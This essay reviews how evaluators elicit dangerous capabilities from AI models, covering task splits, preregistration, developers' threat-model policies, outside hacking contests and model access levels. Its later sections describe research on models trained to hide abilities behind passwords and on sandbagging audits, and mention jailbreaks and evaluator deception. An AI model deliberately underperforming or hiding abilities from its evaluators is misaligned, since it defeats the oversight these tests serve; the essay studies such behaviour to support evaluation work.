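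The Network places agent evaluations outside the guide's scope, which leaves a large gap for anyone testing dangerous capabilities. The Network says that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions about scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability. It refers readers with those questions to other documents, including NIST's draft, which does cover agent systems, and METR's 2024 example protocol. The guide therefore covers a question-and-answer test of biological knowledge but not a test of whether an agent can break into a computer network, where a poor scaffold can do the most to hide an ability. AISI says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

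The Network has also widened the meaning of elicitation. AISI wrote its protocol to find the upper limit of what a model can do. The Network says elicitation need only bring out abilities to the level relevant to the evaluator's question, which may be how well a model performs in ordinary use. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) records the same position among the Network's members, who also agreed that evaluators should report the elicitation they did. The wider meaning makes sense for a company choosing a customer-service model, but it also lets an evaluator follow the guide without looking for a model's best performance, so a reader needs to check which objective the evaluator chose.

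### What a clean split costs when tasks are few

Suppose an evaluator has 60 tasks and follows the Network's proportions, with 3 tasks for exploring, 42 for tuning and 15 held out. The finished agent passes 6 of the 15, or 40 per cent. If p is the success rate and n the number of tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/15) ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 percentage points. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 15 to 65 per cent. Scoring the agent on all 60 tasks would have reduced the standard error to about 6 points, so the split has doubled it.

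The larger error matters if a decision depends on the score. Suppose a developer has set a capability threshold at 50 per cent and the agent's true success rate is exactly that. On 15 tasks, the agent would score 40 per cent or lower about 30 per cent of the time, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. On 60 tasks, this would happen about 8 per cent of the time.

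Skipping the split also introduces error, because it inflates the score. Suppose the evaluator tries ten prompts on all 60 tasks and reports the best score. If every prompt has a true success rate of 40 per cent and the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will average about 50 per cent. The real inflation would be smaller, since a hard task tends to be hard under every prompt and the scores are therefore not independent. In a dangerous capability test, overestimating is at least the cautious error, whereas the random error from a small held-out set can raise or lower the score. An evaluator with very few tasks could therefore defend using all of them as a screening test, because if even the inflated score falls well below the threshold, a clean split is unlikely to change the decision.

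The evaluator could instead hold out more tasks and tune on fewer. That makes the final score more precise but makes the evaluator less likely to find the agent's faults. The table shows the trade-off for a fault that has a 5 per cent chance of appearing on any one task.

| Tasks for exploring and tuning | Held-out tasks | Standard error at a 40% score | Chance of seeing the fault before the final run |
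|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 13 points | 90% |
| 30 | 30 | 9 points | 79% |
| 15 | 45 | 7 points | 54% |

The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters. With 600 tasks, an evaluator could tune on 50 and keep 550, for a standard error of about 2 points. The difficulty arises only with small collections, but tests of long, realistic work tend to be small because each task takes so much labour to build. With a quarter of the tasks held out, the evaluator would need 384 tasks to get the standard error down to 5 points.

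Running each task several times only partly reduces the uncertainty. Repetition averages out the agent's luck on a given task, but it does not make 15 tasks more representative of everything the agent might be asked to do. If half the variance in the example comes from differences between tasks, ten attempts at each would reduce the standard error from 13 points to about 9, and more attempts would barely reduce it further.

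Better statistics may recover some precision. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, which can separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts, to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the mixed models gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. But those benchmarks have far more questions than a typical agent test has tasks, so the gain may not carry over to a set of 15 tasks.

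Having few tasks also makes it hard to judge each change during tuning, as the method requires. Suppose the evaluator tries a new prompt on the 42 tuning tasks, once per task. The new agent would have to solve six tasks that the old one failed, and lose none, for a standard paired test to find the gain of 14 percentage points significant at the 5 per cent level. Many useful changes bring smaller gains, so evaluators with few tasks will end up using their own judgement to keep or drop them, much as they would without a protocol.

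### Writing the plan before seeing the model

Even with a clean split, an evaluator can still report whichever of several defensible scores they prefer. They could report success on a single attempt or success within ten attempts, or stop tuning once they are comfortable with the score. Preregistration, which means writing down the plan before collecting the data, makes such choices visible.

The Network's strict definition of preregistration requires evaluators to document, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model. That could suit outside testers, since they can settle arguments about method before their limited time with the model begins. The Network calls preregistration best practice in its glossary but does not include it among the steps of an evaluation.

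*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller procedure. An evaluation team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan and registers the plan before running anything. The team may return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem, but it must document and justify each departure from the plan. Readers can then compare the published results with the plan.

Elicitation needs that flexibility because nobody can list the right fixes before seeing how the agent fails. An evaluator can still commit in advance to the held-out tasks, the token budget, the scoring rule, a minimum amount of tuning and the score that would count as crossing the threshold. If they promised ten rounds of tuning and stop after four, they have to explain why.

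The evidence for preregistration comes from other fields. Carro and colleagues point to medicine and psychology, where registering plans ahead of time tends to reduce false positives, such as reports that an ineffective drug works. In a dangerous capability test, a false negative is the greater worry because of the developer's incentives. This is closer to a drug company playing down side effects, a problem in medicine that Carro and colleagues also mention. They illustrate their procedure with six use cases, which can show that teams are able to follow it in different settings, but not that it makes results more accurate.

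A preregistered plan can also be weak. A developer could commit in advance to three poor prompts and a small token budget, follow the plan exactly, and report a low score. Preregistration would make the lack of effort easy to see if someone who knew what a serious attempt looked like read the plan.

### Why reproducible results are worth the trouble

The best argument for treating elicitation as an experiment is that other people can check the results and build on them. If an evaluator reports only that a skilled team worked hard and the model scored 40 per cent, a second team has to start again. If the evaluator also reports the baseline, the split, the settings and the record of changes, the second team can reproduce the 40 per cent and then try something new. Making results this easy to reproduce is still uncommon in AI testing. Carro and colleagues cite a review of 24 benchmarks in which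 17 lacked easy-to-run scripts for replicating the published results.

The benefit should grow as developers release more models. Suppose the records from five earlier models show that a better file-search tool added 15 points and that elaborate planning prompts added nothing. An evaluator with one week to test the sixth can start with the tool. The records cannot replace testing, because techniques often transfer poorly between models. AISI also hopes to use elicitation experiments for forecasting, on the theory that what a model can do today with a lot of help indicates what later models will do with less.

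The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a practical reason, because it requires model evaluations to be reproducible, as the Network notes, and to show internal and external validity. An evaluator who kept no record of how they arrived at a prompt would struggle to meet that standard.

### The same prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each?

Elicitation often requires a different prompt for each model, even though a controlled comparison normally varies only the thing under study, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. For example, with a shared prompt, model A might pass 40 per cent of a set of tasks and model B 25 per cent, but after an evaluator tunes the prompt for each model, A might pass 45 per cent and B 50 per cent. Testing with only the shared prompt would wrongly suggest that A is the more capable model and that B falls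 well below a threshold of 45 per cent.

The Network separates how a model produces its outputs from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and the same graders for every model. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose. An evaluator comparing how well a particular prompt works on different models has to keep the prompt fixed, but one measuring what a model is capable of should use a prompt that suits that model, because a poor result from an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what the model can do.

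This answer is largely right for dangerous capability tests, because a developer deciding whether to apply stronger safeguards needs to know what its own model can do more than it needs a fair ranking against other models. But tuning each model separately makes comparisons harder to interpret. Model B may have gained more than model A because it responds better to elicitation, or because the evaluator spent three weeks on B and two days on A. Evaluators could reduce this problem by giving each model the same number of tuning rounds and the same computing budget, while still letting the prompts differ. They could also publish each model's scores with both the shared prompt and its own tuned prompt, which takes little extra work if the shared prompt is already the baseline for tuning.

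## The developers' answer: match the effort to the attacker

Frontier developers decide how much elicitation to do by asking who might misuse the model. Their evaluators try to elicit as much capability from the model as the adversary in a threat model could. A threat model describes who might cause a particular harm, how they would use the AI model to do it, and what skills, money and access they already have. Evaluators can stop much earlier if the adversary is a lone amateur than if it is a state intelligence service.

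OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a detailed version of this rule. OpenAI tries to approximate everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract from the model it plans to release. Its evaluators test a version that doesn't refuse requests, using the highest-capability settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI adjusts these measures to the access it expects attackers to have. For example, it would fine-tune a model if it planned to release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

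The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the Forum's members, asks evaluators to consider how much the relevant adversaries would probably invest, which techniques they could use, and what alternatives they have. Someone who can get the same help from a textbook or another model has little reason to spend a month trying to get it from the model being tested.

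### One model, two kinds of release

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to offer a model through an API, answering customers' requests from its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The adversary in its threat model is five competent programmers with $10,000 for computing who want to break into 50 companies. The developer would test the model differently for each kind of release.

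| Choice | Served through an API | Weights released |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Refusal-free, because the group may find a prompt that gets past refusals | Refusal-free, because the group can train the refusals away |
| Scaffold | The best one the group could build or download | The same, plus any changes to how the model itself runs |
| Fine-tuning | Whatever the developer's own fine-tuning service allows | Further training on examples of successful attacks |
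| Token budget | What $10,000 buys at the API price | What $10,000 buys on rented computers |
| Later improvements | Those that appear before the developer retests or withdraws the model | Those that appear for as long as anyone keeps a copy |

If the API costs $2 per million tokens, the group can spend $200 on each company and buy 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in AISI's 2025 study of nine models. The developer might expect its monitoring to catch the group and close its account long before it spends that much. But if the developer reduced the test budget for that reason, the score would be too low whenever the monitoring failed. OpenAI avoids mixing capabilities with safeguards by assessing them in separate internal reports.

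The refusal-free version serves the same purpose. The Frontier Model Forum says even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with basic fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass refusals). It expects this to remain a good reason to use refusal-free models until security and resistance to jailbreaks improve substantially.

Whether to fine-tune the test model is harder to decide for the API release, because someone might steal the weights. A developer that takes theft seriously will run much the same test as for an open release, while one that plans only for the access it intends to give will skip training on attack examples. The Forum suggests that test models without refusals might also get extra fine-tuning for the dangerous capability, and it does not limit this to models with public weights.

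A developer may also change the terms of access after release. OpenAI says it will apply its framework again if it enables fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds a significant feature that makes its earlier report on the model out of date. It makes an exception for versions that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below "High", the lower of its two thresholds. These ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think their capabilities have increased significantly.

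The attacker's skill matters as well as their access. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers help for novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Its Critical threshold includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A virologist who writes every prompt could get answers that a novice would not know how to ask for. The resulting score may therefore overstate the help to novices but be about right for experts.

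Evaluators can recruit novices instead of guessing what they could do. In a threat simulation assessment, as the Forum calls it, novices attempt a safe stand-in for part of a weapons project, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources. The participants do much of the elicitation themselves, so the results reflect their poor prompting. The Forum still advises caution about negative findings, since a slightly different scenario or a larger sample might reveal an effect. These studies are also too expensive to run for every model.

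### What developers have committed to

OpenAI divides its testing into two kinds. Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated and have preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and can include expert testers, laboratory studies and outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and may recommend no further action if the automated scores are low enough. Good elicitation matters most in the automated tests, because if they miss an ability, OpenAI may never order the deep dive that would have found it.

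OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and is due to change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the planned change as a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early November, when it was still applying the existing Critical level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave that rating to a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and that it had rated the model's predecessor High.

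The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was more explicit about theft. It required evaluators to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2024 wording shows how a developer can apply the principle but should not be read as a current promise.

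The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a somewhat different aim. Evaluators try to give the model suitable scaffolding and other additions, to test the kinds of systems people will probably build with it. A likely commercial product may be a good guide to what an ordinary user could do, but it is a poorer one for a criminal group that has spent weeks adapting a model for break-ins.

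The Frontier Model Forum gives more practical advice than these clauses do. It tells evaluators to work closely with the staff who do the model's later training, because those staff know which techniques work and which ones an adversary could realistically copy. If a model is only a small improvement on its predecessor, evaluators may be able to use earlier tests to estimate the gains from elicitation. A larger jump in capability may require new experiments.

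Much like METR, the Forum sorts failures into three kinds, but it defines the middle kind by the attacker, as limitations that particular adversaries might overcome in some situations but not consistently. Suppose an agent can't read the login page of one brand of office software. METR would treat code written for that page as a trade-off. Under the Forum's approach, the evaluator asks whether the adversary would write the code, and a group that attacks only users of that software probably would.

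For less capable models, the Forum allows a developer to compare a new model with one it has already judged safe, and to skip deeper testing if the new one is clearly weaker. The developer must prompt the models consistently and check that low scores do not come from refusals or deliberate underperformance. The comparison becomes less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a meaningful gain in dangerous ability.

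### A test score as a lower bound

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It repeats this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document about the company's legal obligations.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that a lower bound is not enough, because to release a model without stronger safeguards, a developer must show that the model's capabilities are below the threshold, which requires an upper bound. If the threshold is 60 per cent and the model scores 42, a lower bound shows only that the model can reach at least 42, so it might still be able to reach 60.

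A developer can get from one to the other by adding a safety margin. Let L be the measured score, m the largest improvement that attackers might plausibly add, and T the threshold. The developer can rule out the dangerous capability only if

L + m < T.

In the example, the model stays below the threshold with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 20, so the conclusion depends on m, which nobody can measure directly when the model is released. Evaluators can estimate m from how much earlier models improved after release, but that estimate may be poor if the new model responds differently to elicitation.

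Developers can also use the margin to estimate when to test again. If outside techniques had raised the scores of earlier models by about 1.5 points a month, the 18-point margin would last a year. But if the score of 42 could be 10 points too low because of sampling error, only 8 points of margin remain, which would last about five months. The Forum recommends leaving such a margin, treating results as valid for a limited time, or both.

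The margin may also need to cover further training. Developers often test a snapshot of a model before training has finished, then use automated measures to check that later changes have stayed within acceptable limits. The Forum says these checks are not yet reliable, so developers make conservative estimates of how much a model's capabilities might change.

OpenAI has accepted much of this reasoning without attaching numbers to it. It promises "appropriate" safety margins and says it will reassess its evaluations "as needed". It also says it will record foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. For a cyber test, one such condition could be a new public scaffold that raises the model's score by ten points. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI says it could either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or use a conservative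 upper bound in place of the observed score.

The clearest example of a safety margin in use is Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out capabilities at the Critical level. By 18 August it had responded by requiring its strictest security for work involving Astra, and a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems.

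OpenAI then ran more evaluations, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. By OpenAI's own judgement, the cautious reading had been correct, and it had led the company to act 25 days before it was ready to say that the model had met the threshold. A rule requiring proof would have left Astra under weaker controls for those 25 days.

However, the precautions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring, which also covered some less capable models, added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitored. Costs of that size give a developer a strong reason to choose a small margin, which it can do without changing any test results.

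Once a developer assumes that a model has crossed a threshold, further elicitation for that threshold matters much less, because the safeguards are already required. The effort is better spent on the next threshold or on finding out exactly what the safeguards have to stop.

### Which commitments have legal weight

The Preparedness Framework and the Forum's report are voluntary, but OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of several laws. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It is also OpenAI's public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the EU's code of practice.

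OpenAI's most specific elicitation commitments are in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. When describing risk assessment in its governance framework, OpenAI repeats the lower-bound statement and promises safety margins, but does not mention refusal-free models, the best available scaffolds or fine-tuning before a release of weights. When it published the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements. The duty to comply under California law therefore applies most clearly to the governance framework, which is the less detailed document.

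The EU's code is more demanding. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. The methods it mentions include changing the amount of computation a model uses while answering, improving scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning. Developers must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the model's expected use, for example by giving the model the tools it will have in a product.

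Under the appendix, evaluation teams also need adequate access to the model, including versions with few safeguards, and enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. They need engineers who can check the results for software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. This is similar to METR's rule on spurious failures, but in the code it is partly a staffing requirement.

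Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. Following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance, and a developer that does not sign has to demonstrate it in some other way. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

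In OpenAI's wording, the adversary's ability is the target, but the code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation makes it closer to a minimum. If the adversary is an amateur and much stronger elicitation methods are in common use, the developer cannot safely stop at what the amateur could do.

### What the attacker adds to the other approaches

Matching effort to the attacker gives evaluators a reason to stop, which neither METR's count of five causes nor AISI's checklist provides. In the example of the five programmers, the evaluator can stop when every remaining idea for raising the score would need more money, skill or access than the group has. Another month of work might raise the score, but the higher score would measure the danger from an attacker with more resources.

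The same reasoning shows when a small effort is not enough. If the group could download a better scaffold in an afternoon, the evaluator should include it, however many prompts they have already tried. No fixed number of iterations suits every evaluation. Ten rounds may be far too many for a minor update to a weak model and far too few for a new model whose weights anyone can download.

Matching effort to the attacker also makes test results easier to use in decisions. A government or a company's board can weigh the danger if it is told that "a five-person group with $10,000 could probably succeed against 40 per cent of these targets". It would learn little about risk from "the model scored 40 per cent after six weeks of tuning" alone. The statement about the group holds only if the test tasks resemble real targets, but readers can at least dispute its assumptions.

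### Who chooses the attacker?

A developer can get a lower score by assuming a weaker attacker. Suppose a model passes 25 per cent of its tests with elicitation that a novice could manage, 45 per cent with what a criminal group could manage and 65 per cent with what a state could manage. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the developer can report that the model is below it by leaving states out of the threat model. An auditor who read every transcript would find nothing wrong, because every run would be genuine.

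OpenAI's framework limits this freedom in several ways. OpenAI publishes its thresholds, and those for biological weapons specify what kind of person would benefit. It compares what a novice could do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise each time another company releases a dangerous model. Its evaluators generally use the best scaffolds and top settings, which moves their effort towards the high end of what attackers might do. The Safety Advisory Group must review and approve each threat model, and OpenAI says it takes advice from outside experts.

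These limits help, but the developer still makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group is internal, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. The cyber thresholds in the Preparedness Framework describe what the model can do and how well protected its targets are, but not how much an attacker would spend. The governance framework is more specific, referring to "small organizations", but it gives no budget either. An evaluator could use either one million or one hundred million tokens and claim to have matched the attacker.

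The size of the harm a developer considers also affects which attackers count. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's governance framework uses a much lower bar, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Many more people could attempt an attack of this smaller size, and some of them would need much less help.

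Even an accurate description of one attacker can understate what many attackers will find. If 100,000 people try to misuse a model and each has a one in 10,000 chance of discovering an unusually effective method, about ten will succeed. A team of five evaluators with the same skills probably won't. The Forum points out that attackers can also combine models, using one that is good at generating ideas and another that is good at carrying them out. A developer that tests its model in isolation may therefore find a weakness that a real attacker would overcome by using another developer's model.

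### When the tools improve after release

Scaffolds and prompting methods keep improving after the developer has finished testing, often rapidly once a new model is out. The Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. Even if an evaluator matches the attacker's effort perfectly on release day, the test result could be out of date within months.

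The developers answer this with margins and repeat testing, which is reasonable for a model behind an API. If a new scaffold raises the model's score from 42 to 58 per cent, the developer can retest, add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. But this depends on the developer continuing to check for such improvements. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's "as needed" wording lets the company decide when to retest, and it has little commercial reason to look for a result that would force it to restrict a product already on sale.

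Repeat testing is much less useful for a model whose weights are public, because a developer that learned the model had become more dangerous could not recall the copies. The margin at release would have to cover every improvement anyone might make while the model remains useful to attackers, including fine-tuning methods that do not exist yet. A developer that wants to release weights therefore needs a score well below the threshold, even if a careful test has matched everything today's attackers can do.

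## The outside critics' answer: let someone else try to do better

METR, AISI and the developers all rely heavily on the evaluators' own account of how hard they tried. Even if an evaluation team explains every failure, splits its tasks cleanly and matches a realistic attacker, readers have only its word that nobody could easily have done better. Outside critics want a more direct check, in which someone else gets the model and tries to beat the score. METR suggested such a second team in 2024 but did not require one.

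If a developer reports 20 per cent and an outside team gets 45 per cent from the same model on the same tasks, the first score was too low, whether or not the developer acted in good faith. If the outsiders get only 22 per cent, the first score becomes more credible, but how much more depends on their skill and on what the developer let them do with the model.

### What the critics ask for

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected practices for developers in *model evals for dangerous capabilities*. He asks them to offer their models before release to outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. The evaluators should get at least a version that doesn't refuse requests and has no filters on its inputs and outputs, and preferably the means to train it further. He also wants them to be free to publish their findings,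 because a developer could otherwise keep an embarrassingly high score to itself.

Stein-Perlman also says developers should show that their scaffold is at least as good as a public one, a check that needs no access to an unreleased model. OpenAI did something like this for its o1 model by reporting results with Agentless, which was then the best scaffold for a well-known software repair test. If a developer's private scaffold scores below the public one, readers can see that its elicitation was weak. Stein-Perlman accepts easier tests or weak elicitation as long as the developer is running the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold.

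Stein-Perlman was blunter the following year. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he accused the companies of under-eliciting their models. He wrote that nothing held them accountable for testing well, and that outside evaluations sometimes suggested stronger capabilities than the companies' own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar observation about cyber tests, where third parties reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater capabilities in some models than pre-deployment testing had measured.

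Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, thinks the problem goes beyond the developers. Its paper *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) argues that a better technique could overturn almost any negative result. One of its examples comes from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, where Google's Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 with a new way of combining the model's answers. GPT-4 was ahead when both models instead answered each question 32 times and the majority answer counted. Days later, Microsoft set another record with a different technique.

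Apollo therefore wants the field to develop agreed methods and statistical guarantees, as aviation did, before laws and release decisions depend on test results. A second team can show that a score was too low even without such standards. The standards matter more when the second team also fails to get a higher score, because readers then need to know how strong the evidence from a failure by competent people is. In July 2026 Apollo went further and called for third-party assessments of training runs to become a standard part of frontier AI safety.

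### A competition to beat the testers

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, tried the critics' idea in public. Both work at Palisade Research, which had already seen how much elicitation could raise a score. Earlier work had reported success rates of up to 40 per cent on InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and a Palisade team reached 92 per cent after five weeks of elicitation. In another case, Meta's testers reported 5 per cent success at exploiting one kind of memory error, and Google's Project Zero raised that to 100 per cent with straightforward changes to the agent.

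Palisade held its first competition in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests. AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to solve the same 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, and the agents had to work without human help. The organisers offered $7,500 in prizes. They set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half the challenges.

Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges, and the best ranked 20th among 403 registered teams. The agent Palisade used to set the difficulty solved 14. Petrov and Volkov credit crowdsourcing for the high scores, but one of the four top agents was also Palisade's, off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest. Palisade could have found most of the improvement by trying a second scaffold itself.

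The second competition, *Cyber Apocalypse*, is better evidence for the critics. It was held a week later, with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 registered teams. The best agent, CAI, was entered by an outside team and solved 20 challenges. Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Palisade had not designed its software to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If Palisade had been the only tester, the best score would have been 8 per cent instead of 32 per cent.

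In METR's terms, this was a spurious failure. A careful reading of Palisade's transcripts would also have exposed it, but the outside team's result revealed it without anyone having to read them. However, Petrov and Volkov did not compare the agents using the same underlying model, so some of the gap may come from the models rather than the elicitation.

Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, prizes for getting the best performance out of an AI system on a given task. Organisers already hold hundreds of capture-the-flag contests each year, so a government could add AI tracks for little more than the cost of prizes and coordination. Petrov and Volkov present bounties as a complement to in-house elicitation and suggest that developers use them to find abilities their own staff have overlooked.

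The prize money was less than the true cost of the work. CAI's makers spent about 500 hours developing their agent, so even the whole $7,500 would have paid them $15 an hour. Another entrant, who also solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the first contest, spent 17 hours. That contest was too easy to show how much the extra work had improved CAI. Palisade also invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents. None accepted, although one it had not invited did enter. Petrov and Volkov suspect such firms already have customers or other ways to prove themselves.

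An open contest also works much better for testing some dangers than others. A developer can't give an unreleased, refusal-free model to hundreds of strangers, and nobody should offer a public prize for eliciting the best help with a biological weapon. For those tests, the outsiders have to be a small group the developer trusts, and the developer has to decide how much access to the model to give them.

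### How much of the model an outsider can reach

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels, each of which includes the one before it.

| Access | What the developer allows | What an elicitor can try |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending prompts and reading the answers, in some cases with the model's reasoning visible, refusals trained out and filters off | Better prompts, tools and scaffolds; checking whether a low score comes from refusals |
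| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, changing how the model picks each word, seeing the probabilities behind its choices and observing some of its internal activity | Training the model to show an ability; measuring success more precisely from fewer runs |
| White-box | Reading and changing all of the internal activity, and training the model towards any objective | Altering the model's internal activity while it works; looking for abilities that never appear in its answers |

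Seeing the probabilities helps most when a task has a short answer. If a model gives the right answer 2 per cent of the time, an evaluator who asks it ten times has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing that answer (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). An evaluator with grey-box access can read the 2 per cent probability directly.

Charnock and colleagues then define three access levels by combining these depths with the information and time an evaluator receives. Level 1 pairs black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. Level 2 adds grey-box access, a detailed description of the developer's own test methods and the settings it will use in deployment. It is meant for larger jumps in capability. Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and the design of the developer's scaffold. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

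An outside team that can see the developer's scaffold and transcripts does not have to spend its first week rediscovering what the developer already knows. Without that access, the team may score lower than the developer just because it started from nothing, and its failure would then provide little evidence about the original test.

The three levels are also meant to interpret the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues read level 1 as the minimum under the code. They think developers can already provide level 2, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the risks that remain. They found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model.

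*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a narrower proposal. Under strict security protocols, government institutes would test models as they are before developers add safeguards. That would exclude most independent researchers, but a second team would test the models that would do the most harm if leaked.

### Testing the elicitor against a known answer

When two teams both fail to find an ability, nobody can tell whether the model lacks it or the methods are too weak. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An elicitor then tried to restore the good performance without the password.

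Because the researchers have the password, they know what the model can really do. If L is the locked score, P the score with the password and E the score after elicitation, the share of the hidden ability that the elicitor recovered is

(E − L) / (P − L).

For example, a model might score 10 per cent when locked and 60 per cent with the password. An elicitor who gets it to 50 per cent has recovered four-fifths of the hidden performance. This calculation is impossible for an ordinary model because nobody knows P.

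Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, even some hidden behind a different password. But when the examples were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, adding more examples did not solve the problem. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, still recovered most of the performance, provided the examples gave it an adequate starting point.

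In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more methods and built a second kind of test model whose real ability is harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the real ability of both kinds, but steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the second kind. Combining methods seemed to help, but the researchers concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

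In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the test as a contest between two teams. One prepared five models, two of which were hiding abilities. The other had to identify those two without being told how many there were. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and judged only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

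Training was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at revealing which models had hidden them. Fine-tuning on one correct example from the test itself brought both deceptive models up to full performance, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the contest, because the second team had run out of time. Training on a different task failed for the model that hid just one ability. Training the models not to refuse did not help either, and made them worse at most tasks.

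Taylor and colleagues also found that training on one example improved some honest models, which led the second team to wrongly suspect them. Such a gain is useful, whatever its cause, to someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model could become. But training can also teach the answer, as it did when several models reached nearly 100 per cent at noughts and crosses. The computer opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the example. Training raised one deceptive model's score on a hacking test by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so an evaluator could have badly overestimated how much the model had been hiding.

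These experiments give the critics a good argument for deeper access. Evaluators with black-box access can use only prompts, tools and scaffolds, and prompting was unreliable on the harder models. The most successful method, fine-tuning, needs at least grey-box access. AISI acknowledges in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that developers often don't give outside evaluators the access the promising methods need.

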